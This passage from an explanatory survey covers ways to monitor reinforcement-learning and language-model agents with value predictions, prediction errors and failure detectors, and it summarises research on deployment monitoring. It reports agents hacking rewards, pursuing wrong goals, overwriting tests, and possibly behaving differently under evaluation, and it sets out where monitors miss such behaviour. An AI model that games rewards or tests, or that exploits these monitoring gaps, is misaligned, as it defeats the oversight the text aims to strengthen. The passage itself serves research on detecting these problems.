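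The researchers tested MCVL on four gridworlds and on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten runs of each. In the robot tasks they added false rewards, such as a one-time bonus of 50 for holding an arm in a small hidden region for 15 consecutive steps. The ordinary agents learned to hack the reward. In all seven tasks, the final performance of agents trained with MCVL was comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with MCVL.

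Another variant, which compared the agent just before and after each training step without training copies ahead, did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy changed noticeably, the value estimates and the reward model's scores had already risen to match the hack. This is the most direct experimental evidence for fading surprise, and it suggests that a monitor that checks the current critic only after behaviour changes will often be too late.

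Much of the benefit came from the frozen reward model. When the researchers removed the check and trained the agent on the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial data, the agent matched the true-reward agents in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a gridworld with a sometimes-absent supervisor, where the reward model was inaccurate. In one run with a four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. A frozen critic is a better reference than one that keeps learning, but an agent that trains against it can still exploit its errors.

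MCVL comes with a guarantee. Suppose the score of each copy is within ε of its true expected return. Two scores can then mislead the comparison by at most 2ε, so MCVL always rejects a transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. If the simulator is exact and there are enough runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest value error)

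The gridworld experiments mostly used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. If the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.05 and the value estimate by more than 1, the combined error is at most 15.7 × 0.05 + 0.21 × 1, or about 1. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 2 for each accepted transition, where the best possible return is 20, and many small losses could add up. The researchers expect the real errors to be smaller because both copies share the same estimates and many errors cancel.

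The harder assumption, which nobody can verify in advance, is that the "largest error" covers every state, including those where the hack happens, and measures the distance from the *intended* reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, agents learned to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the race. If a reward model had already learned to assign high reward to boosts, it would also assign high reward to this behavior, and MCVL would not reject it. In a gridworld where a bucket made every tomato plant appear watered, MCVL worked only with a simulator that tracked the plants' true state. Unfamiliar surroundings also made the reward predictions unreliable and the rejections less consistent, as happened when the number of supervisors increased from one to ten, a purely visual change.

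### From training runs to deployment

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training, where an agent receives thousands of rewards and changes in response to each batch, so it applies best to agents that keep learning after deployment. For those agents, the onset times are mainly a reason not to assume a fixed "safe" period at the start, since hacking began anywhere from the first step to step 478. Training steps can't be converted into days of operation.

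MCVL itself would be hard to use on most deployed agents. In the standard gridworld set-up, each check trains two copies of the agent for 5,000 updates, and the method needs somewhere to run them. It also restarts the episode after a rejection, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for an agent deployed in an office building. A less demanding version would hold back surprising transitions until a person had reviewed them.

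In a frozen agent, positive surprise can expose a loophole that was absent from training, but detecting one that was present requires a check that doesn't depend on the agent's critic. How fast hacks spread through training hardly matters here, because the agent's policy doesn't change.

Audits can cover both if the operator chooses them in two ways. Phoning the recipients of the deliveries with the largest positive errors would find new loopholes quickly, and also clear the robot when the cause was only a propped-open fire door. Finding hacks that cause no surprise requires random calls. If 20% of credited deliveries are fake and the operator checks one in every 100, the operator will find the first fake after about five calls on average, or 500 deliveries.

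## What can be watched when no reward arrives after deployment?

Without a measured reward, an operator can't calculate the full TD error. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls a setting *measurable deployment* when an agent of limited capacity still receives a reward signal during use. For example, Cursor can measure how often programmers accept code edits suggested by Cursor Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and Lyft can count the rides completed under its system for assigning drivers. The paper argues that such agents should never stop learning, but an operator could also use the same signal to monitor them.

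Behdin and colleagues concede that the reward signal can be rare, late or missing. A factory can install enough instruments to score everything a Roomba robot vacuum does, but in a home the robot gets sporadic feedback at best. A worn sensor can also make the signal misleading.

### Which error goes missing

If reward comes only at the end of an episode, most of the prediction errors can still be calculated without measuring it. The parcel robot earns nothing before the handover, so an operator can enter a reward of zero for every earlier step and calculate the error from the critic's predictions. In the delivery where nobody answered the door, this gives the first two errors, 0 and +0.9. The third error, −10, revealed the failure, but the monitor can't calculate it without the final reward, which depends on whether somebody took the parcel.

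The errors before the last step also telescope. With the usual discounting, they sum to the final prediction minus the first, so they contain only information already in the critic's predictions.

An operator can replace the missing reward with late reports of success, hand checks of a sample of cases, or estimates from a model trained to predict the reward. Otherwise, the operator can stop comparing predicted value with reward and watch the predicted value alone.

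### Late labels and sampled checks

Late labels are the simplest substitute. The operator stores the critic's opening prediction and, when the result arrives, subtracts the prediction from it. The surprise is the same as before, only later. If the robot makes 50 deliveries a day and recipients report problems after two days, every alarm is delayed by 100 deliveries. Recipients also need to report successes, because if only dissatisfied recipients reply, every robot will look bad.

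*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test for deployed models whose true labels arrive after the prediction, possibly in delayed batches. The test keeps a lower confidence bound on the model's average error since deployment. This bound holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it constantly without raising the probability of a false alarm. The test raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance, so that harmless shifts don't trigger it.

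An average taken since deployment responds more slowly to a change the longer the agent has been running. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the failure rate jumps by 20 points after 1,000 deliveries. The true average passes the tolerance only after another 333 deliveries, and statistical uncertainty delays detection further. If the jump comes after 10,000 deliveries, the average takes another 3,333 to pass the tolerance. A CUSUM doesn't have this problem. An operator could also restart the average every month, but each restart would need its own allowance for false alarms.

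Checking every case by hand is usually too expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many verdicts from an automatic judge. For the parcel robot, the judge might be a model that inspects the last camera image of each delivery, while a person phones a few recipients. In its simplest form, the estimate is

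failure rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − judge's rate) on checked cases

Suppose the judge marks 4% of 1,500 unchecked deliveries as failures. In 100 checked deliveries, it marks 5% as failures, but phone calls show that 12% failed. The judge's rate is 7 percentage points too low in the checked deliveries, so the estimated failure rate for the unchecked ones is 4% + 7% = 11%. If the operator picks the checked cases at random, this correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy, and the method gives little weight to a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

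In the experiments, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. For an image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only labels at about step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Stronger judges shortened the delay, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450. The delays were still long, even though the default settings allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm at some point.

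A critic could serve as the judge if its value is the predicted probability of success. The estimated success rate would then be the average prediction on unchecked cases plus the average value-prediction surprise (result minus prediction) on checked cases. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar, using the image classifier's own confidence in place of a judge, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

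If the critic shares the agent's proxy goal, its predictions stay high and all the evidence must come from the checked cases. In the CoinRun calculation, a monitor needed about 21 levels to detect the wrong goal. With one level in 16 checked, the agent would play about 340 levels before the monitor raised an alarm.

### A reward model can repeat the critic's mistake

Some agents already learn from partial feedback by training a reward model, which estimates the reward whenever nobody measures it. A monitor could use the same estimate. If r̂ is the estimated reward, the calculated error is

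r̂ₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = true TD error + (r̂ₜ − rₜ)

Any mistake in the reward model therefore changes the computed surprise, and can cancel the signal completely. If the reward model learned from the same deliveries as the robot that drives to the far end of the corridor, it may have learned to recognize the place instead of the handover. When the recipient moves to an office halfway along, the reward model still returns 10 at the far end. This matches the critic's prediction, so the error is 0 instead of −10.

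More deliveries of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations of the reward fit them equally well. The monitor would be comparing two predictions that rely on the same coincidence, so their agreement wouldn't show whether anybody received a parcel. A reward model is a useful check only if it uses different evidence, such as readings from a scale that registers when somebody lifts the parcel, or labelled deliveries in which the person is somewhere other than the delivery location.

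### Using the predicted value as the alarm

Robotics researchers have mostly treated a low predicted value as the warning instead. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, did this with robots that opened latched doors in office buildings. The robots had learned by imitating human demonstrations, so they had no critic. The researchers added a value output and trained it on earlier attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. The target was +1 at the end of a successful attempt and −1 at the end of a failed one, and it shrank towards zero for earlier moments.

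The robot asked for help when the value stayed at or below −0.15 for 20 consecutive frames, or two seconds. On more than 2,000 recorded attempts by real robots, 86% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 81% of the failures. A classifier that gave every frame of an attempt the same label reached 73% and 74% on those measures. Cutting the wait to half a second lowered the F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.81. Catching 97% of failures came with 57% false positives. Gokmen and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold using the same attempts they report, so results on new attempts would probably be slightly worse.

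Precision also depends on how often the robot fails. The published figures imply that about a third of the test attempts failed and that the monitor flagged about 7% of the successes. If the monitor flagged failures and successes at the same rates for a robot that fails 15% of the time, as the researchers' deployed policy did, about 68% of alarms would be correct. For a robot that fails 1% of the time, about 11% would be correct.

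### Why a good success forecast is a value function

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, start from a different question, which is how to judge a forecast of success that changes during an episode. Their measure is the *sequential Brier score*. At each time step, it is the average of

(f − Y)²

where f is the forecast probability of success, and Y is 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better.

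Suppose that, given everything that has happened so far, the robot will succeed with probability p. The average score is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome. The second is zero only when f equals p, so the best forecast is the true probability. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25. If success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, p is also the value, so the value function is the forecast with the best score.

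TD learning can therefore train the forecast. At each step, the method penalizes the squared difference between the current forecast and the next one, except at the last step, where it uses the outcome in place of the next forecast. The next forecast comes from a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, which keeps training stable. The usual alternative compares every forecast in an episode directly with the outcome, which makes early forecasts noisier because they depend on all the later chance events in that one episode.

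An accurate forecast also gives the alarm threshold a clear meaning. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of episodes, and the operator stops it whenever its forecast chance of success falls to 0.2. Out of 1,000 episodes, the 100 that would fail all reach this threshold. Because the forecast is accurate, 20% of the episodes stopped at 0.2 would have succeeded. If the forecast moves in small steps, the operator therefore stops 125 episodes, 25 of them unnecessarily. Some of the other 100 stops may come too late to prevent any harm.

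Real forecasts are less accurate than this, so Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. They record how the predicted probability of failure changes during successful episodes and use these records to compute a threshold that varies over time. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its predictions stay below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

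The method was tested on four vision-language-action models and compared mainly with SAFE, a 2025 detector by Gu and colleagues that uses the model's internal activations. In the simulator LIBERO, successful episodes stop early while failures run to the time limit, so a detector could score well just by measuring length. The comparison therefore cut every episode to the length of the shortest one for its task. The table gives AUROC on tasks that weren't used to train the detectors.

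| Model and robot | Better of two SAFE versions | Best of three TD versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.695 | 0.727 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.639 | 0.684 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.832 | 0.730 |

The TD versions did best in four of the six cases, mostly by small margins, and did clearly worse on the WidowX arm. In a stricter comparison that keeps SAFE's recurrent network and changes only the training method, AUROC rose in three cases, including from 0.650 to 0.829 for π0, and fell in the other three. The evidence for better probabilities is stronger, since a TD version had the lowest Brier score on unseen tasks in all six cases.

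For OpenVLA and UniVLA in LIBERO, the best TD version used only the probabilities the model assigned to its actions, so an operator could monitor some models without access to their internals.

The forecasts did not transfer to new environments. A predictor trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO had an AUROC of only 0.537 on the WidowX arm, barely above chance. Each new environment would probably need its own labelled episodes, which is a drawback for a method meant to replace missing labels.

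### Requiring two signals

Without labelled failures, a monitor can look for signs that usually accompany failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines two such signs and needs only successful episodes for training.

FIPER monitors two signs: unfamiliar observations and uncertainty about what to do. To detect unfamiliar observations, it trains one network to imitate the outputs of a second, randomly initialized network on familiar observations. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between the two networks' outputs measures novelty. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible action plans for the same observation and calculates how widely they scatter. It sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

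The researchers compared this rule with a rule that requires only one score to exceed its threshold. The results are averages over five tasks, three simulated and two real. The "band" is a conformal limit like the one described above, while the "quantile" is a simpler limit set separately for each time step.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time, as share of maximum episode length |
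|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score | Band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Both scores | Quantile | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Quantile | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both scores removed most of the false alarms, but it delayed true alarms and missed more failures. The either-score rule looks fast largely because it flags almost every episode. Even the most cautious combination in the table flagged 16% of successes, although the researchers set the false-alarm limit between 1% and 10%. That limit is guaranteed only for successes under familiar conditions, but the tests included changed objects and positions.

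A detector can also rank dangerous moments very well and still give too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations while a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Within failed episodes, it ranked the steps just before failure above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. But when the image was clear, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such episodes in the main test, but warnings far outnumbered failures.

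Much of this is due to the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set so that 95% of individual steps stayed below it. That still leaves many steps above it in an episode of several hundred. A limit on the highest score in a whole episode, or a rule like the door-opening robot's two-second wait, would give fewer warnings. The AUROC is also inflated because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. When the camera image shook instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

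Recent work has turned to what an alarm allows the operator to do. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure before the robot carries it out. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It returns the robot to an earlier state and measures whether different responses can still complete the task, and what resources they require. By this standard, a correct alarm has no value if it comes when no response can still complete the task.

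### A low value is not a surprise

A low value means that the critic predicts failure, while surprise means that an earlier prediction was wrong. They often occur together because a falling value produces negative prediction errors even when nobody measures reward, but in the cases that matter most here, one occurs without the other.

| Situation | Predicted value | Surprise before the result is known | Surprise once it is known |
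|---|---|---|---|
| Routine success | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Robot's arm drifts towards the door frame and hits it | Falls | Negative | Little more |
| Task is too hard from the start | Low throughout | Near zero | Little |
| Agent confidently pursues a wrong goal | High | Near zero | Strongly negative |

Predicted value works well for detecting failures of competence. The door-opening robots had often hit door frames during data collection, and people had labelled those attempts as failures. The predicted value could therefore fall when an arm approached the frame again, before the impact. The level of predicted value is also the better signal when a task is hopeless from the start.

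When an agent has learned the wrong goal, past episodes contain no similar cases to learn from. In CoinRun, the critic's output was highest near the wall, so an alarm for low values would have been least likely to sound as the agent finished running past the coin. A rule like FIPER's might make this worse. If the agent consistently plans to run right, its action plans vary little, and an unfamiliar coin position can't set off the alarm by itself.

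Human labels could change this, because a person who labels a robot's attempts judges them by the intended goal, whatever the robot learned to pursue. A value predictor can learn that driving past a recipient's door ends in failure, but only if the labelled deliveries include some to recipients halfway along the corridor. None of these robot studies tested their detectors specifically on agents with a known wrong goal.

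### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

Another option, from research on ordinary classifiers, is to estimate from unlabelled data whether errors have become more common. These methods could apply to an agent if each episode were treated as one case and each failed episode as an error. They all need assumptions to replace the missing labels.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. They use labelled data to find a cut-off for the predicted error above which most cases have large errors. Suppose 10% of the labelled cases are flagged for exceeding this cut-off, and a fifth of those flags are wrong, so wrong flags make up 2% of all cases. After deployment, the monitor flags 25% of cases. If wrong flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, at least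 23% must have large errors. The alarm goes off when a lower bound calculated this way rises significantly above its original level.

The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests with artificial shifts, it explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the cut-off method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected only 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years in census data, the cut-off method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

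The false-alarm guarantee rests on the assumption that wrong flags don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can miss failures. In the parcel robot's training, driving to the far end always succeeded, so the second model would predict success for the misdirected deliveries too. It would raise no wrong flags, so the guarantee would hold even if the robot failed every delivery.

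Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, instead monitor disagreement between predictions, using a method called D3M. It learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer and draws many alternative sets of predictions from it. For each batch of new cases, it measures the largest disagreement between any of these sets and the model's usual answers. D3M raises an alarm when this disagreement exceeds a high percentile of its level on familiar data. They prove that the method detects harmful shifts and tends to ignore harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data have changed and how the correct answers depend on the data.

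All the alternative predictions use the same internal features, because only the last layer varies. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the diversity of the predictions and add extra randomness to compensate. But randomness can't make up for features that leave out the coin, so the operator would still need a label or an independent sensor to find out that the agent missed it.

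## Do language-model agents make value predictions that can be monitored?

Language-model agents, which work through a request by writing text, running commands or calling other software, usually have no critic to monitor. An operator can instead get a value prediction from the model's internal activations or from a second model. On short problems with checkable answers, these predictions separate likely successes from likely failures moderately well. They are much worse at identifying which step of an attempt went wrong, and step-by-step surprise depends on that ability.

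### Why the critic is usually missing

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the prediction. If one answer in four is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.75, and each of the others gets −0.25. The standard version also divides these advantages by the spread of rewards in the group. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't require a value for a half-finished answer.

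*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. Dropping the critic saves memory and simplifies the code, and many developers thought its estimates were unreliable. One reason for the unreliability, according to *GRPO-λ* (2025), is that pretraining has already made the language model competent when reinforcement learning starts, so a new critic has to catch up. Developers who do train a critic discard it when training ends, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

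The group average is a rough value prediction for the start of a task, but an operator could calculate it only by running the same task several times and grading every result.

Critics may come back into use as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs. The critic helped most when each training step used few attempts, but on longer and more complex tasks it still helped at larger numbers of attempts. In one set of runs, agents typed commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns. The agents trained with a critic scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher with 128 or 512 attempts per step, and the two methods tied with 2,048.

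However, an operator couldn't simply keep that critic for monitoring. During training, it received the tests that would grade the task and a description of the target state, neither of which the agent could access. A user who asks an agent to repair a program seldom has a complete set of tests for the repair, so a monitor would need a critic that works without them.

### How accurate are the critics that exist?

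Researchers often measure a critic by its *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

If G is the return and V is the critic's prediction, G − V is the value-prediction surprise for the rest of the attempt. When the critic's explained variance, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), is zero or below, the critic predicts no better than a constant, and an operator could chart the success rate instead. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was true of a small language model's critic for roughly the first 150 training steps on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Critics were still useful on the paper's multi-turn tasks. In a simulated web shop, PPO, which uses a critic, reached a success rate of 25.2%, compared with 14.3% for GRPO, which does not.

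Li and colleagues trained a critic on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55 after 800 steps. If a critic's opening predictions explained 55% of the variance in results, the surprise would have 45% as much variance as the results. By the simple delay formula, a CUSUM on the surprise would then detect the same change in a little under half as many tasks as a CUSUM on the success rate.

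On finished answers, this critic separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. It did almost as well after 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an AUROC of 0.958, but mostly because it could tell hard problems from easy ones. Li and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same problem. In that comparison, the critic's ranking started near chance and reached 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and 0.84 after 4,096.

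The second comparison is the relevant one for surprise within an attempt. The opening prediction already reflects the problem's difficulty, so later changes should depend on how the attempt is going. For the first thousand tokens, the critic's predictions contained little information about that.

The critic was also biased against long answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43. If an agent's tasks became longer without becoming harder, a monitor built on such a critic could report repeated negative surprise even though nothing was wrong. When the researchers used the raw score as a reward, the bias led the model to shorten its answers by 73% within 100 training steps. The critic's scores weren't reliable probabilities either. Across nine saved versions, the best cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from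 0.46 to 1.08, so an operator would have to recalibrate the scores for the specific critic and model in use.

A frozen critic's ranking of a language model's answers showed no significant decline over 310 steps of the model's further training in the runs that stayed healthy, which is encouraging for monitoring. The ranking did get worse in a run where the model almost stopped finishing its answers, a behavior absent from the critic's training. These results come from one small model working on mathematics.

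### Reading a value from inside the model

A language model might contain a usable value prediction even if nobody trained a critic. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each number a neuron.

They trained a *value probe*, a small two-layer network that predicts reward from one layer's hidden state. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with almost no discounting (γ = 0.99999), so an accurate probe gives the probability that the model will answer correctly. Training minimizes the sum of squared TD errors over the whole answer. This objective also favours predictions that change gradually, which would make sudden surprises smaller, unless the code holds the new state's prediction fixed during each update, as Francis-Meretzki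 and colleagues do for robots.

The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest total weights. The AUROC barely changed until fewer than 1% of the neurons remained, and they called these remaining neurons *value neurons*. The pattern held in several model families and on mathematics, science questions, short programming problems and instruction-following.

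The probe's signal is low-dimensional but only moderately accurate. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and on the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.52. The probe's figures use the best level of pruning in each case, which probably inflates them slightly. In a separate test on mathematics, the AUROC at the last token of the answer was mostly above 0.8.

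A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems also worked on an easier set, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.66 for question length. The value neurons were largely in place before reinforcement learning. The top 1% of neurons in a base model and in two models trained from it had an overlap (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set) of 0.28 to 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random choices. So critic-free training doesn't rule out this kind of monitor if the operator has access to the hidden states.

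### What happened when the researchers removed the neurons

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this in four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
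| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% |

Four more controls targeted unusually large activations, influential weights and similar features in one layer. The most damaging control lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons in that layer lowered it by 38.2. Removing the value neurons hardly changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall, raising it by 3.6 points on one and lowering it by 3.0 on the other.

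These neurons matter for solving problems, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses them as value predictions. Reasoning may be more fragile than recalling a fact because small disruptions can accumulate over a long answer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They warn that the selected neurons may overlap with others that have large activations, and that probes trained on different answers may select different neurons. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

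A monitor needs a prediction that stays accurate in deployment, whether or not the causal claim is true. The experiments that removed neurons provide little evidence about whether predictions stay accurate there.

### Predicting the surprise itself

The study also looked for neurons that track TD errors directly. It calls them *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells whose firing resembles such an error. The name refers only to this similar computational role, not to feelings or motives.

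To estimate the true errors, the researchers split each answer into paragraphs. At every paragraph break, they had the model complete the answer several times and used the share of correct completions as the value. For example, if 8 of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 3 of 10 after it, the paragraph has an error of about −0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state. This probe, too, worked about as well with a small fraction of the neurons as with all of them.

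In a few published examples, the activity of one neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall results are much weaker. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none.

Even this figure applies only to large surprises, because the researchers trained and tested the probe on paragraphs with an estimated error above 0.3 in either direction. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15, partly because of sampling noise. If the true success rate is 50%, two estimates from 10 completions each will typically differ by about 0.22 even if the paragraph changed nothing. A live monitor can't be restricted to paragraphs with large errors, because finding them would require generating all the extra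 completions.

The published method is also hard to use live because it rescales each neuron's activity by its average and spread over the whole answer, including the part after the paragraph in question. An operator would have to use a running average and spread instead, and check that the probe still worked.

The predictions were nonetheless useful for search. The model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and the probe picked one. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for the best alternative. But choosing among continuations of the same text is easier than raising an alarm, which requires a threshold that means the same thing in different tasks.

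Subtracting successive outputs of the value probe may be simpler for a monitor. Xu and colleagues suggest future work on whether changes in value can predict errors. They haven't tested models above 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing.

### Marked correct is not what the user wanted

Xu and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a grader would mark the answer correct. In an agent, surprise from such a probe would concern whether the agent passes the grader's test, which can differ from whether it does what the user wanted.

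A coding agent that overwrites its tests, as Wu and Tang's models did, can cause the same positive surprise as one that fixes the bug, if attempts that overwrote tests passed in the probe's training data.

Some harm would cause no surprise. If the agent deletes a user's files while writing a working program, the chance of passing the tests may not change. The same is true if the user asks for a faster program and the agent speeds it up by removing a safety check that no test covers.

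The probe's labels determine what its surprise means. If people label overwritten tests as failures, a good probe's prediction should fall when the agent starts to overwrite them, which gives a negative error. An operator could also use the user's later verdict as the label, though users sometimes accept bad work. Either way, somebody has to recognize enough failures to train the probe, and the agent's hidden state has to contain information that distinguishes them from successes. In CoinRun, the agent's features apparently left out the coin, so relabelling alone would not have helped.

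Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a gap between a model's internal value prediction and its visible behaviour might help reveal that the model acts differently under evaluation. For instance, an agent might report that a job went well while the probe predicts failure. This use doesn't require the probe to capture the user's intent, but the hypothesis would need separate tests.

### Success scores from outside

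An operator without access to hidden states can have a second model score the agent's work. Models that score every step are called *process reward models*. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes those that estimate whether a step is correct from those that estimate the probability of eventual success. These estimates can differ because a correct step can lead to a dead end and a model can recover from a wrong one. Only the second kind is a value function, so only changes in its scores are TD errors.

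The survey also reports that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. This is a problem for a monitor, which has to work when these things change.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn such scores into an alarm with a controlled false-alarm rate. Their experiments included two agents that call tools. After each call, another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, estimated the probability of success. The method compares how likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a failed task and in a successful one:

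M = probability of these scores if the task fails / probability of these scores if it succeeds

Nobody knows these two probabilities, but we can estimate their ratio from a simple classifier's output using Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of tasks normally succeed, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. If the classifier gives this task a 40% chance of success, the odds of failure are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and M = 1.5 × 4 = 6. By this estimate, the scores are six times as likely in a failing task as in a successful one.

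If the ratio is exact and the task is heading for success, M behaves like the winnings from a series of fair bets, as in an e-detector, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Real ratios are estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from data instead. They record the highest M in each of a set of successful tasks and place the threshold near the top of these values, with a margin for sampling error.

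On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful attempts.

| Alarm rule | Successful attempts flagged | Failed attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below the limit | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with the data-based threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The classifier uses all the scores so far, so it can respond to a sudden drop as well as a low level. This probably makes E-valuator the closest published method to value-prediction surprise for tool-using language models. However, it tests each attempt separately and doesn't look for a change across many tasks.

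Flagging 31% of successes would be too many for most deployments. If an agent succeeded in 800 of 1,000 tasks, these rates would give 248 false alarms and 156 true ones, so about 39% of the alarms would be correct. Lower limits need more data. With the researchers' settings, a limit of 1% requires at least 765 successful calibration tasks before the method can raise any alarm. The guarantee also assumes that new successful tasks resemble those used for calibration.

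Early alarms saved some computation. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator ended failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

### Watching for drift across conversations and tasks

Other monitors look for gradual changes in a deployed model's behaviour without predicting success. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection and lists possible causes: different users, a new model version, altered documents in the model's search system, or changes to its tools. Any of these could also shift a value-prediction chart, so an alarm would not identify the cause.

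Published tests show that the baseline is hard to set. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied long dialogues in which reasoning quality declined. It developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, with 18 drifting and 12 stable dialogues for each. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule caught 6 of the drifting dialogues for one model and 1 for the other within 33 turns. A simple threshold on another measure caught 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the stable dialogues.

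In the ordinary dialogues, the decline began at the first turn, so there was no earlier period to use as a baseline. An agent that accumulates a long history during a task could have the same problem. Baselines from the same stage of earlier, successful tasks would avoid it.

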